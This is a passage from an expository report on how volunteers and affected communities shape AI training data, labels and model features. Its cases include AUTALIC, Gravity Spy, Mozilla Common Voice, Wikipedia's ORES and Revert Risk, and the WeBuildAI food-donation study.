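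The annotators had favoured more detailed categories when working alone, but in the co-design session they settled on labelling each sentence as either anti-autistic or not. This two-way choice produced the highest agreement. Comparing sentences produced the lowest agreement and took twice as long as using a scale.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the categories. The annotators also gained practice, learned how their colleagues thought, and labelled different sentences in each round. A second group that kept the original categories would have helped separate these effects. Annotators were also less willing to call a sentence "not ableist" when they worked in a group, so some of the agreement may have come from caution in front of others.

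Simplifying the scheme had a drawback, too. The annotators agreed to count sentences that needed more context as not anti-autistic, which puts a veiled insult in the same category as a harmless remark. Rizvi also warns that annotators may count a reclaimed slur as hostile if they cannot tell that its author is autistic. A moderation system trained on these labels could then remove autistic people's own posts.

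AUTALIC, which Rizvi built with nine annotators, put several of the lessons into practice. It presents each of its 2,400 Reddit sentences with the surrounding text. Annotators could change their earlier labels, add to a glossary of terms, and use a separate label for sentences that needed more context. Even with more context and better definitions, the task remained difficult, and agreement among the three people who judged each sentence averaged only 0.25 on Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure for groups.

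Rizvi then tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, against the annotators' majority labels. Performance was measured with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are ableist) and recall (the share of ableist sentences that the model flags). BERT scored 0.43 before training on AUTALIC and 0.90 afterwards, though Rizvi found that it still raised too many false alarms. Four newer language models, which were given instructions but not trained on the dataset, scored between 0.09 and 0.59. These models were small and are now dated, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

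BERT's improvement shows that a model can learn AUTALIC's labels, but it doesn't show that revising the categories produced a better model. Rizvi did not train a model on the earlier schemes for comparison. Even if she had, each model would have had an advantage on labels from its own scheme. A fair test would need judgements separate from the schemes' labels, preferably from a broad group of autistic readers.

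### From "sparrows" to a retrained classifier

Gravity Spy allows a more direct comparison, because volunteers and LIGO's experts each assembled examples of the Crown class. EcceruElme had proposed this class under the name "sparrows". Volunteers had already been tagging odd glitches and debating whether they were crowns, sparrows or serpents. They also used a tool that finds similar-looking images, and read the detectors' public logs for clues about causes. Moderators checked that a proposal was complete and new before LIGO's experts reviewed it.

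The volunteers' collection supplied 265 training examples. The experts selected 400 examples of the same noise, which they called Fast Scattering. Soni and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each version and applied both models to the glitches from LIGO's third observing run, which lasted from April 2019 to March 2020. The percentages of glitches below are for the Louisiana site and count only classifications made with over 90% confidence:

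| | Old model | Volunteers' version | Experts' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, all classes | 7,932 | 9,496 | 9,631 |
| Examples of the new class | None | 265 | 400 |
| Accuracy on held-back images | Not compared | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Glitches in the new class | None | 24.0% | 27.1% |
| Glitches in Scattered Light, later Slow Scattering | 40.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |

About a quarter of the site's glitches were a type of noise missing from the old categories. Once scientists could count these glitches, they could also study their causes. The glitches became more frequent when the ground shook, for example as trains passed, and the larger sample revealed two varieties linked to different kinds of ground motion.

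Soni and colleagues also tested each model on the other's glitches from the new class. The experts' model classified over 99% of the volunteers' Crown glitches as Fast Scattering. The volunteers' model classified about 85% of the experts' Fast Scattering glitches as Crown and about 14% as Slow Scattering.

The mismatch arose because the volunteers and experts had found the same category, but the volunteers' examples covered a narrower range of it. Of the volunteers' 265 examples, 221 came from a test period in March 2019, whose images had reached the website first. The volunteers' glitches were mostly quieter than the experts', so the model trained on them often failed to recognise loud ones.

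The model in regular use probably learned the class from the experts' examples. The latest training set in Zevin and colleagues' history of the classifier has 9,631 images, exactly as many as the experts' version, and *Performance of iDQ ahead of LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA's fourth observing run* (2024), a paper on another tool for detecting noise, gives the same figure. The volunteers' work still gave LIGO independent evidence that the class was real. Before proposing Crown, they had also discovered two other classes that the developers added after the second observing run.

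Most proposals have less effect. By 2023 volunteers had drafted more than 30, and some went unanswered for many months. The project trained students to review them, but the students became busy or moved on. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team decided on two of the proposals.

Photon Calibrator Meadow, a glitch class proposed in November 2024, looks like a field of small flames. Volunteers used public logs and correctly suspected a fault in the equipment that calibrates the detector. Almost all the glitches occurred within one hour, and they stopped after engineers fixed the fault. The team decided not to add the class for now, because an option with no new examples would only confuse volunteers and the model.

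The proposal for a Vibration class had been pending since May 2019 when the 2025 paper announced that Gravity Spy would add it. About 90% of the volunteers' examples from Louisiana coincided with thunderstorms. The volunteers had suggested three possible subtypes, but the scientists found that these often occurred within seconds of each other and decided to treat them as one class. The volunteers could not have checked the timing because the website showed them only the date of each glitch.

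The new categories come from a small, experienced group of volunteers. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the project has attracted 37,000 people, but Zevin and colleagues found that the median volunteer classified two images before leaving and that fewer than 12% had ever posted on the discussion boards.

The fourth observing run ended on 18 November 2025 (LIGO, 2025). *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy* presents a newer classifier designed for that run. In mid-2026, Gravity Spy's project page still invited people to classify glitches and help trace their causes. The team was about to retire many images and keep those with less certain labels. New data depends on the detectors' next run. In April, LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA Observing Run Plans* (2026) scheduled that run for late October or mid-November, while the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics'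 *Astronomy with gravitational waves* gives a target of mid-January 2027.

### Comparing and reusing datasets

If every group writes its own categories, other researchers may struggle to combine the datasets or test one group's model on another's data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems usually require consistent labels. With separate Spanish and English schemes, a researcher could not directly compare the number of excuses for perpetrators in Mexican and British newspapers. Revising the categories causes the same difficulty within a single project. When Soni and colleagues reclassified a fifth of the third run's data with the experts' model, 42% of the Louisiana glitches in the sample received a new label.

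One reply is that a common scheme can make datasets look more comparable than they are. If English speakers read "passionate outburst" as exaggeration and Spanish speakers read it as an excuse, the combined count of their labels has no clear meaning. Separate schemes at least show that the two groups interpret the phrase differently.

Projects could also share a core set of categories and add local ones. Participants in both the Spanish and English workshops wanted to record reports that neglect the victim, so that category might belong in the core, while terms such as "dowry death" could stay local. The core would still need testing in each language, since people can agree on a category's name but apply it differently.

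Where labelling schemes already differ, researchers can sometimes convert labels from one to another. Rizvi, for example, reduced several sets of labels to ableist or not ableist. This works when each detailed category fits entirely inside a broader one, though the lost detail cannot be recovered from the new labels. It fails when categories only partly overlap, as they would if one scheme sorted sentences by the harm they do and another by the words they use.

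A translation between two label schemes is more trustworthy if people or models have applied both schemes to the same items, as Soni and colleagues did with Crown and Fast Scattering. They also had evidence from outside the labels, because ground sensors showed that both classes became more common as a train passed. No instrument can measure whether a sentence is ableist or a report blames the victim, so translating between schemes for labelling such text depends much more on judgement.

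Publishing each annotator's labels, as Rizvi planned to do for AUTALIC, makes the data easier to reuse because later researchers can combine the labels differently. Gao and colleagues suggest also recording annotators' reasons and confidence. These records would help a later team decide which items to review, but the team would still have to relabel the data for any distinction that nobody had recorded.

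## How contributors change the platform and the data it collects

Relabelling can correct old data but cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Every collection tool limits what people can contribute. Volunteers who read prompts aloud can supply only the words in those prompts, and people who cannot use the website cannot contribute.

Mozilla Common Voice has changed several of these limits, often after volunteers complained about them. It is a public collection of recorded speech for training speech-to-text systems. Mozilla started it in English in 2017 and opened it to other languages in 2018.

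### How volunteers record and check speech

Volunteers do almost everything on Common Voice. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) describes how some submit sentences, others read them aloud, and others check the recordings.

 

Checkers listen to a clip, compare it with the text and vote it up or down. In *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), an audit of the Pashto recordings, Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash explain that clips with enough favourable votes join the validated set, which developers use for training. Clips with too few votes wait for more. Volunteers can also give their age, sex or gender, and accent, all of which are optional.

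The first version had 1,368 hours of speech in 19 languages. Version 24.0 had 38,932 hours in 289 languages, including 25,886 hours that volunteers had validated, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). Version 26.0 added another 598 hours in 2026. Mozilla's *Release live* for that version reports that about a quarter of scripted recordings were still awaiting validation.

Mozilla publishes a new version of the dataset roughly every three months. Since version 23.0, in September 2025, people have had to download the data from a separate site, Mozilla Data Collective (Mozilla, *September dataset release*, 2025).

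### Accents, variants and scripts

Common Voice originally let people choose an accent only from a fixed list. Anyone whose accent was missing had to propose it on GitHub, a website used mainly by programmers. Mozilla asked contributors, language communities, linguists and users of the data about the problems with this system, and Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* reports their answers. Some people felt that calling their speech an "accent" belittled it. Large, scattered communities thought they might have to register a new language, which would split the data. New communities often didn't know how to classify themselves and found it hard to change their classification later.

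Mozilla responded by letting people describe their accents in their own words. Its announcement of the feature thanked everyone who had joined the feedback sessions or answered a survey, and named five of them. This is good evidence that contributors influenced the change, although they did not control it. In an earlier consultation on languages and accents, Mozilla's *Feedback needed* promised to seek consensus but named one person who would make the final decision.

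The new field produced much more varied data. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, examined the accents that 14,822 contributors to the English collection gave. After merging different wordings of the same accent, they counted 164 accents, of which only 16 came from the old list. About two-thirds of the descriptions were geographical. Others concerned fluency, social setting or tone of voice, such as "educated" or "sassy". One person wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP is Received Pronunciation, a prestigious British accent).

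However, most of the new descriptions were each given by very few people. Seventeen speakers gave Midwestern United States, two gave London and one gave New York. Two voices are too few to test reliably whether a speech recogniser works for Londoners. Nobody checks the accents people give, and the old list stayed on the page, where it may have influenced their answers. Reid and Williams did not train a model on the new descriptions, so their study does not show whether the extra detail improves speech recognition.

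Common Voice treated the difference between Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini as one of accent, although the two differ in vocabulary and their speakers would not easily understand each other. Mozilla therefore introduced an optional "variant" tag for differences too large to call accents. Each language community decides whether to use it and for which forms of speech, with an initial limit of ten per language. A developer can then train on all the Swahili recordings or select one variant, and volunteers don't have to translate the website again for each variant. Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours* (2022) credits a group of volunteer language representatives with feedback on variants and on collecting sentences.

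Languages with more than one writing system were harder to accommodate. Mozilla planned to support several scripts in one dataset from 2022, giving Serbian and Konkani as examples. But Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited version 17.0 in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* and found that its language codes still did not specify a script.

They also found that language codes alone did not reliably identify the language or written standard of the text. Norwegian has two written standards, Nynorsk and Bokmål. Of the sentences in the Nynorsk collection, 65% were recognisably Nynorsk, 8% were Bokmål and 14% mixed the two. The rest had no distinguishing words. Cantonese speakers could contribute to either a Cantonese collection or one for Hong Kong Chinese, and at least 40% of the sentences in the Hong Kong Chinese collection were also Cantonese.

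This confusion can make a recogniser look worse than it is. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words a model substitutes, deletes or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct text. "I" is *eg* in Nynorsk and *jeg* in Bokmål, so a model that recognises the word but writes it in the other standard makes one substitution. Lau and colleagues tested a model trained on Bokmål and got an error rate of 49.1% on Common Voice's Nynorsk collection, against 23.8% on a mostly Bokmål dataset. Deletions and insertions were similar on the two datasets, and most of the extra substitutions were differences in spelling.

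### Gender options

The change to the gender field came mainly from Mozilla. The field had offered male, female and other, partly to match other datasets and partly because gender-diverse people face violence in some places where Common Voice collects speech. Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* explains that the old options did not reflect the team's values and that many people found them hurtful. It does not mention a consultation or a request from contributors. Mozilla drew up the new list, then told volunteers about it and invited questions before making the change.

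From February 2024, people could choose female/feminine, male/masculine, intersex, transgender, non-binary or "don't wish to say". Mozilla deleted existing "other" answers because it did not want to guess what people had meant.

Offering more gender options does not make people fill in the field. In the Pashto recordings in version 24.0, 58% of clips were labelled female, 0.26% were labelled male and 42% had no gender label. No clips were labelled intersex, transgender or non-binary. Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 unlabelled clips and thought many of the voices sounded male, but they treat this only as an illustration because nobody can reliably tell a person's gender from a recording. Still, a developer who relied on the labels would probably conclude that hardly any men had taken part.

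### Where the sentences come from

Volunteers once struggled to find out where to submit sentences. People recording the sentences found typos, text in the wrong language and sentences too long to read, and wanted a way to report these problems. Mozilla used these complaints to plan a sentence-collection tool, asked for comments and let volunteers test an early version.

The forum thread *Sentence collection tool development topic* shows how the developers handled the testers' requests. They fixed a skip button that recorded a verdict on the sentence. They postponed a simpler review process, and kept a confusing login page but added an explanation. One tester thought people should not review their own submissions. The developers disagreed because many volunteers would submit text written by somebody else. They also refused to require a capital letter at the start of every sentence, since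 some scripts have no capitals.

Another volunteer had permission to use seven years of articles from a news website and asked to upload them all at once. The developers insisted that every sentence go through the tool's automatic checks and community review, but said they were adding a way to paste in large amounts of text. A language needed 5,000 sentences before its speakers could start recording, so slow submission could delay the recordings.

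The developers hoped to move the Sentence Collector to the main Common Voice website during 2019, but did not do so until 2023. At that point it accepted only one sentence at a time, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The new Common Voice Sentence Collector*. Mozilla later allowed batches of up to 1,000 sentences. Mozilla Foundation's *Small batch sentence submission comes to Common Voice* describes this change as part of a promise to make contributing faster. Contributors must give the source of their text and may not submit sentences that AI has written or translated.

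These arrangements did not prevent poor prompts. While Mozilla was planning the tool, German volunteers complained that they kept seeing sentences of the form "A is the capital of B". Lau and colleagues later found repetitive, template-like sentences in several languages in version 17.0. They suggest that contributors may have misunderstood the guidelines or not known how repetition affects a model.

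Lau and colleagues also found very short prompts. The early tool limited prompts to 14 words, but Common Voice had no strict minimum, and in 35 languages the median recording lasted less than four seconds. Taiwanese Southern Min had 21 hours of audio but only about 10 hours of speech. Its prompts were mostly short phrases or single words, so the silence before and after the volunteer spoke took up much of each recording. A recogniser trained on these fragments might fail at a longer task such as subtitling a video. They recommend measuring such datasets in words instead of hours.

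### Newer ways to contribute

Reading aloud also differs from ordinary talk. In 2024 Mozilla tested a version of Common Voice in 11 languages that asked people questions and recorded their answers. It had planned to show the questions in batches, as it did with sentences for reading, but switched to one at a time after feedback from the trial, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice navbar changes and Spontaneous Speech*.

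Natural speech brings new problems because someone has to transcribe it and decide how to handle hesitations such as "um". By December 2025 there were 62 of these datasets, but Mozilla held back the English one because of quality problems. In the December release, Mozilla also standardised the tags for hesitations and other disfluencies. One volunteer replied that the guidelines didn't explain how to use the tags or whether to translate them into other languages. Without an answer, two careful volunteers could transcribe the same hesitation differently.

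Mozilla's *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* lists other requests and how Mozilla responded to each. Communities wanted to host speech they had collected elsewhere, so Mozilla built Data Collective. People using the data wanted documentation, so Mozilla asked speakers of each language to write it. Groups that needed a different recording process would be able to build their own apps and send the clips to Common Voice. This is Mozilla's own account of what people wanted, and it leaves out any requests that Mozilla turned down.

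Because of Data Collective, the Kenyan language Dholuo now has a separately collected dataset with its own licence, as well as its ordinary Common Voice dataset.

### Filming objects without seeing the screen

ORBIT gave contributors more control over what they recorded. Blind and low-vision people used their phones to film their own belongings. The videos were meant for training apps that learn to recognise a particular person's things from a few examples. Such an app should be able to pick out its user's own keys, whereas a general recogniser might identify them only as a set of keys.

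Earlier datasets for learning from a few examples consisted largely of curated images. For *ORBIT*, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) wanted the more varied footage that people record in everyday life. Someone who cannot see the screen may film an object from an odd angle or leave part of it out of the frame, and an object-recognition app has to handle such footage. The published dataset has 3,822 videos of 486 objects. Some videos show an object alone, and others show it among other things, which is closer to what a person would film when looking for it at home.

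Because participants chose and named the objects, the videos include not only wallets and television remotes but also white canes, Braille displays and devices that signal when a cup is full. Sighted researchers listing household objects could easily have missed some of these.

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) also uses the dataset, taking 1,069 clips from 51 participants to test much newer models that can interpret both video and text. Sorting the objects into 92 general groups for this test makes answers easier to compare, but recognising that an object is a cane is a different task from recognising one's own cane.

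### Translation and chatbot data

Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, also let participants choose the languages. In 2020 Wilhelmina Nekoto and colleagues described how its members, some with no formal training in the field, gathered text, trained translation models and judged the results. The community produced benchmarks for over 30 languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. Kim and colleagues list it as one of the few projects in which researchers and participants were not clearly separate.

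Contributors who chose a language could not always choose the text used to train its model. Many of the models were trained on translations of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, because these existed in so many African languages. The training data therefore contained plenty of religious vocabulary but little news or conversation. In 2022 David Adelani and colleagues, many of them Masakhane members, assembled news translations in 16 African languages. They found that a few thousand good translations could substantially improve a model already trained on a large multilingual collection.

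The research lab of the AI company Cohere applied a similar approach to chatbots in a project called Aya. Contributors wrote questions and answers in their own languages, corrected existing examples and rated one another's work. In 2024 Shivalika Singh and colleagues published about 204,000 of these examples in 65 languages, from contributors in 119 countries. They reported that many people contributed only one or two examples, and one or two frequent contributors dominated some languages.

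Cohere's first Aya model followed instructions in 101 languages and outperformed earlier open models on most of the tasks its developers tested. The volunteers' examples don't fully explain this result, because the developers also trained the model on far more material translated or converted from existing datasets. Later in 2024, Cohere released Aya 23, which covered only 23 languages so that the model could devote more of its capacity to each. A language could therefore be left out of the next model even if it had volunteers and data.

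### Making platforms easier for neurodivergent people

Some people want to contribute but find the tool difficult to use. In November 2026, Zooniverse's *Neuro-inclusive Digital Citizen Science* introduced a framework to help people with autism, ADHD, Parkinson's disease, brain injuries and many other conditions. Its 91 recommendations cover 11 areas, from instructions and screen layout to privacy and how moderators handle conflict. Eighty-nine neurodivergent volunteers and allies from 11 countries developed the framework, drawing partly on a 2024 survey of 7,873 Zooniverse users.

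One autistic respondent missed an instruction because it was in parentheses. When they realised the mistake, they had a meltdown and could not face another Zooniverse task for a couple of months. Others worried about making errors and wanted to know whether their work was useful. The framework therefore recommends plain instructions with examples, reassurance about mistakes, and a way to skip or flag difficult items. Letting people skip items they don't understand could also make the labels more accurate, because they have less reason to guess.

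The framework's recommendations come from volunteers' accounts of what helps or hinders them, and its effects have not yet been measured. To test one recommendation, a project could randomly assign newcomers to the old or revised instructions, then compare how many continued and how accurately they classified items with known answers. It would also need to check the results for neurodivergent volunteers separately, because they may be too few to affect the overall average much.

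### Many contributors, but few voices

A tool open to everyone may still collect most of its data from a few people. Common Voice's Pashto collection grew from less than two hours of speech in June 2023 to 2,769 hours by December 2025. This was a major achievement for a language that has more than 60 million speakers and had long lacked a large public collection of speech. But the 6,654 people with validated recordings contributed very unequal amounts.

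Jahani and colleagues measured how unevenly speakers contributed clips using the Gini coefficient, G = 1 − 2∫₀¹L(p)dp, where L(p) is the share of clips that came from the least active fraction p of speakers. G is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 as a few people supply almost everything. For Pashto it was 0.941, the same as if about 390 people had recorded equal amounts and the other 6,260 had recorded nothing.

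The recordings were also unbalanced by age. People in their twenties and thirties supplied 79% of the clips, and people aged sixty or over supplied less than 0.1%. Volunteers had validated only 35% of the recorded hours, compared with 87% for Persian, because recording had grown much faster than checking.

Persian has a similar concentration of speakers. Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Neyshekar*, compared its Common Voice recordings with a smaller collection of their own, for which one person reviewed every clip:

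| | Common Voice 26.0, Persian | Neyshekar |
|---|---|---|
| Validated hours | 373 | 99 |
| Contributors | 4,338 | 190 |
| Contributors who supplied half the hours | 27 | 23 |
| Contributors with under a minute of speech | 63.9% | 17.9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.871 | 0.657 |
| Effective number of contributors | 70 | 46 |

The effective number of contributors is 1/Σs², where s is each person's share of the hours. Two people count as two if they record equal amounts, but as about 1.2 if one of them records 90% of the hours. For Persian, Common Voice had 23 times as many contributors as Neyshekar but only about one and a half times as many effective contributors.

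Amirivojdan and colleagues also trained two speech recognisers on about 32 hours from each collection. On a separate set of Persian speech, the versions trained on Neyshekar had word error rates about eight percentage points lower. This shows that a large open collection can be less useful, hour for hour, than a small, carefully planned one. It doesn't show that heavy contributors harmed the Common Voice models, because Neyshekar also had longer sentences, more informal language and stricter checking. Its team also generated 82% of its prompts with language models, which Common Voice's rules would forbid.

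Making a tool easier to use won't necessarily spread the work more evenly. A simple website attracts people who record a few sentences and leave, while features such as uploading 1,000 sentences at once mainly help people who already contribute a lot. Adding languages can also leave contributions uneven. Between versions 22 and 23 of Mozilla's dataset, the reported number of languages rose from 137 to 286, but the hours of speech rose by only 6%. Unless Mozilla changed how it counts languages, most of the new ones had very little recorded speech.

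The hours of speech and number of speakers vary widely between languages. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 speakers. For Mbum, a language of Cameroon, Mozilla Data Collective lists ten hours from seven people. In version 17.0, Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole each had recordings from only one speaker. A model trained on one person's recordings may learn that person's voice and microphone along with the language.

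Developers could limit how much they use from each speaker, but they would lose a lot of data. Limiting the 27 busiest Persian contributors to an hour each would discard roughly 160 of the collection's 373 hours. The same limit would leave at most seven hours of Mbum, still from the same seven people.

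## How contributors change a model's features and objectives

Contributors can influence a model's features and objective as well as its data. They can point out that a model relies on a misleading feature or overlooks a useful one, as Wikipedia's volunteer editors did with ORES, a service that scored edits and articles. Developers can also build people's preferences into the formula that a system maximises. Researchers tried this with a food charity in Pittsburgh that needed to decide who should receive each donation.

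### How Wikipedia's editors got a model

People edit English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day. Each edit appears before anyone reviews it, and volunteer patrollers look for damage afterwards. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) estimates that checking every edit in every language would take 483 hours of work a day, even at ten edits a minute. A reasonably good classifier that picks out the edits most likely to be damaging could cut this work by about 90%.

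The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, operated ORES so that a wider range of editors could help develop classifiers. Earlier projects had mostly served English Wikipedia and patrollers who wanted to remove vandalism quickly. By 2020 ORES offered 110 classifiers across 44 languages. Halfaker's account is an insider's, since Halfaker led the development of ORES, and it focuses on cases that went well, although the editors it names could check what it reports about them.

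A model began with a request. To request a model that grades articles, a person filled in a form describing which quality levels the community used and how editors assigned them. Staff judged whether the idea was feasible, then worked out with the requester exactly what the model should predict.

To get labels, the engineers next wrote scripts to collect trace data that many language editions already had, such as grades editors had left on articles' discussion pages. They needed local editors to explain what the grades meant. English Wikipedia had seven levels, Italian five and Tamil three, and editions with the same scale could apply it differently.

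Where no suitable records existed, the requester recruited other editors to label a sample in a tool called Wiki Labels. Some models needed tens of thousands of labels. The tool hid who had made each edit, to stop labellers from judging beginners or anonymous editors more harshly.

The engineers then chose features, often with volunteers' help, and trained the model. After each launch or major change, they asked its users to look for mistakes. A pattern in those mistakes could lead the engineers to add a feature, remove an old one, or ask the labellers a different question.

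### Four corrections

Patrollers changed what ORES predicted. When the engineers began discussing a model of "damaging" edits, patrollers explained that they wanted to respond very differently to edits meant only to cause harm and edits that made an article worse but looked like honest mistakes. Wikipedians call the second kind "good-faith" edits and try to answer them constructively.

The team therefore had labellers record damage and good faith separately, and trained a model on each. A patroller could use the two scores together to find vandalism, or to find newcomers who needed help. This mattered because, as Halfaker and Geiger explain, fast and impersonal treatment of newcomers had helped reduce the number of people editing Wikipedia.

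On Portuguese Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote features for the article-quality model. An editor called GoEThe had requested the model after hearing about others like it at a conference, and another volunteer, Chtnnh, helped refine the scripts that collected existing grades. He7d3r, a Portuguese Wikipedian, then added features based on the community's list of vague or exaggerated words that editors already told one another to avoid, such as *visionário* (visionary) and *brilhante* (brilliant).

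He7d3r could program, and the engineers provided access to one of their servers for experiments. Few contributors could have done the same work, but the list came from ordinary editing practice. Halfaker and Geiger do not report how much the new features improved the model's grades.

Italian Wikipedia editors found an error that the engineers had introduced. Vandals often write English slang in other languages' Wikipedias, so the team gave most of its patrolling models a feature that counted informal words, including "ha". In Italian, *ha* means "has", so an editor's correction to a verb could look like vandalism.

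Rotpunkt, the volunteer who had asked for the Italian model, created a page where patrollers could list its false alarms. Within hours they had sorted the examples under headings, including corrections to the verb "to have". The engineers removed "ha", Italian for "has", from the Italian list but kept "hahaha", and Halfaker and Geiger report clear improvements. The sorting helped because several false alarms with the same verb pointed to a particular line in the feature list, while a single one might have been bad luck.

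Basque editors asked the team to remove a feature based on category links, which file an article under headings such as a profession or a place. Their small Wikipedia had drafted a quality scale but had never graded its articles, so there were no past grades to train the model on. One volunteer helped the engineers choose a varied sample of articles, using rough signs of quality such as length, and set up labelling with the new scale. After about a year of use, the volunteer noticed that the model seemed to put too much weight on category links.

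The engineers removed the links from the model's features and retrained it. It performed slightly worse on test data, but editors said its grades matched their idea of quality better.

### When test scores and editors disagree

The statistics in the Basque case measured only how well the model agreed with one set of labels, so the case does not show that they were wrong. If good articles in the labelled sample tended to have more category links, counting the links would help the model match the labels, both in training and in testing. The links could still be a poor guide to the quality of other articles, or of the same articles after someone had added a few more links.

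The kind of mistake a model makes matters too. One model might grade 82 of 100 articles correctly but give high grades to several two-sentence articles with a dozen categories. Another might grade 80 correctly, with every mistake off by one grade. The first is more accurate, but an editor looking for articles that need work might well prefer the second.

Features that are easy to change can lead to bad advice when a tool uses a model to suggest edits. Sage Ross, who built tools for students writing Wikipedia articles, had ORES rescore a draft as if it had one more heading, image or citation, then recommended whichever change raised the predicted grade most. A similar tool using a model that gave too much weight to category links could recommend adding categories when an article needed better text.

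The editors' verdict also has weaknesses. They had asked for the change and may have expected it to help. Halfaker and Geiger don't report how far the score dropped or how many editors preferred the new version. A better test would have shown editors only the articles that the two versions graded differently and asked which grade was better, without revealing which version gave it. If editors still preferred the version without links, the developers would have good reason to accept a lower score.

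Overall accuracy can be especially misleading when the thing a model looks for is rare. One ORES model for English Wikipedia was tested on 19,445 edits, of which editors had labelled 743 damaging. The model classified 94.6% of the edits correctly. A program that labelled every edit harmless would have been correct for 96.2%, without catching any damaging edits. ORES therefore published several other statistics, including precision and recall.

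Complaints from users also exposed a bias that the ordinary test results had largely hidden. Soon after ORES launched, people reported that it judged anonymous editors too harshly. The engineers took a set of test edits and changed only the information about who had made them. One type of model flagged nearly all the edits as damaging when the editors were labelled as anonymous or new, but a gradient boosting model could still tell good edits from bad ones.

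Even that better type of model could score an edit differently if its author was anonymous. For one edit, changing the author from registered to anonymous raised the estimated chance of damage from 6.1% to 8.8%. Users could run this experiment themselves without knowing how the model worked, because ORES let them change a feature and see the new score.

### Who decides how to use a score

ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and someone had to choose the threshold at which a patroller or a program would act. At a threshold of about 0.3, the English model caught 75% of damaging edits and spared patrollers from checking 88% of all edits. Out of 1,000 edits, patrollers would check 120, find roughly 26 damaging ones and miss about nine. That may suit people who can look at each flagged edit, but it would be a very poor threshold for a program that removes edits automatically,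 because about 94 of the 120 flagged edits would not be damaging.

A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built such a program, PatruBOT, and set its threshold too low. Confused editors asked the ORES team why the service scored their work badly. Spanish editors collected examples of PatruBOT's mistakes, agreed that it should stop until someone fixed it, and had an administrator block it. SeroBOT, which used a higher threshold, replaced it in 2018. The editors could do all this without retraining the model or asking the Foundation's permission.

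Being able to choose whether to see a model's scores also helped persuade Dutch editors to try it. When two of them proposed an article-quality model, others objected that an algorithm could not measure the qualities they cared about. These editors became more favourable once they learned that the model would use Dutch grades and that its scores would be shown only to people who chose to see them. The community then approved a trial.

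Editors had less control over which models existed, because the ORES team had to approve every one before launch and could change or remove it later. The team refused several requests for a plagiarism detector, which would have needed a vast collection of copyrighted text and much more computing power. It never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers, and usually worked on no more than two requests at a time.

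Halfaker and Geiger write that the team could instead have required a community to agree before launching a model, or built every requested model unless the community objected. Either rule would have given editors a stronger say. In practice, editors helped design models and governed some of their uses, but did not own the service.

### From editors' labels to past reverts

In 2023 Wikimedia began moving its models from ORES to a newer system, Lift Wing. Wikimedia (2023) told developers that the old servers were nearing the end of their planned life and that all existing models were already available on Lift Wing. A temporary layer let most older tools keep working unchanged, though Wikimedia warned that the layer was not a complete replacement.

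The more important change for contributors was Revert Risk, a family of models that estimate how likely other editors are to undo an edit. They learn from past reverts, so they do not need a labelling campaign. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a task on Wikimedia's public work tracker, Phabricator, staff offered Revert Risk to one tool's developers as a more precise replacement for the damaging and good-faith models.

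A revert shows that somebody undid an edit but not whether the editor meant well, so training on reverts loses the distinction patrollers had asked for. Past reverts can also reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. If patrollers have been too quick to undo anonymous edits, a model that accurately predicts their behaviour will flag too many of them. For this reason, Halfaker and Geiger had long worried about treating all past reverts as correct answers.

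Local corrections are also harder with Wikimedia's language-agnostic version of Revert Risk. It works across languages, so editors can't correct it by extending a Portuguese word list or removing the Italian "ha". They can still report mistakes, but a change made for one language could affect many others.

The older approach, however, left many communities without models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis* sets out a plan to bring the new filters to more than 150 Wikipedias that lack the damaging and good-faith models. Egyptian Arabic, one of the small editions that staff discussed, had 26 active editors a month and over 100,000 edits. Those editors probably could not have labelled the tens of thousands of examples that the older approach required before it could help them.

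In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, staff initially describe the new filter as an addition to the older ones and suggest trying it first on editions without ORES models. They originally favoured a single threshold of 0.95 for every edition because separate thresholds could be difficult to maintain. Under the later plan, staff analyse the selected editions, starting with Thai Wikipedia, to find thresholds that keep false positives below 15%.

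Both tasks were still open in March 2026. The rollout's stated hypothesis is that people who use a new dashboard with these filters will patrol more edits than people without it. An increase would show that patrollers were more active, but not whether they agreed with the model. Researchers have compared the old and new models more directly, using edits that volunteers labelled.

### Turning people's choices into a scoring model

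ORES's contributors changed how a model recognised damage or quality. Deciding who should receive donated food is different because people can agree on all the facts and still want different outcomes. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries.

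The charity's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and on busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might correct this, but it could also mean longer drives for volunteers, because many donors were in wealthier areas.

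Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors. Participants received $10 an hour. The study did not include the people who would eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these clients knew too little about deliveries to weigh the effects on everyone involved. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

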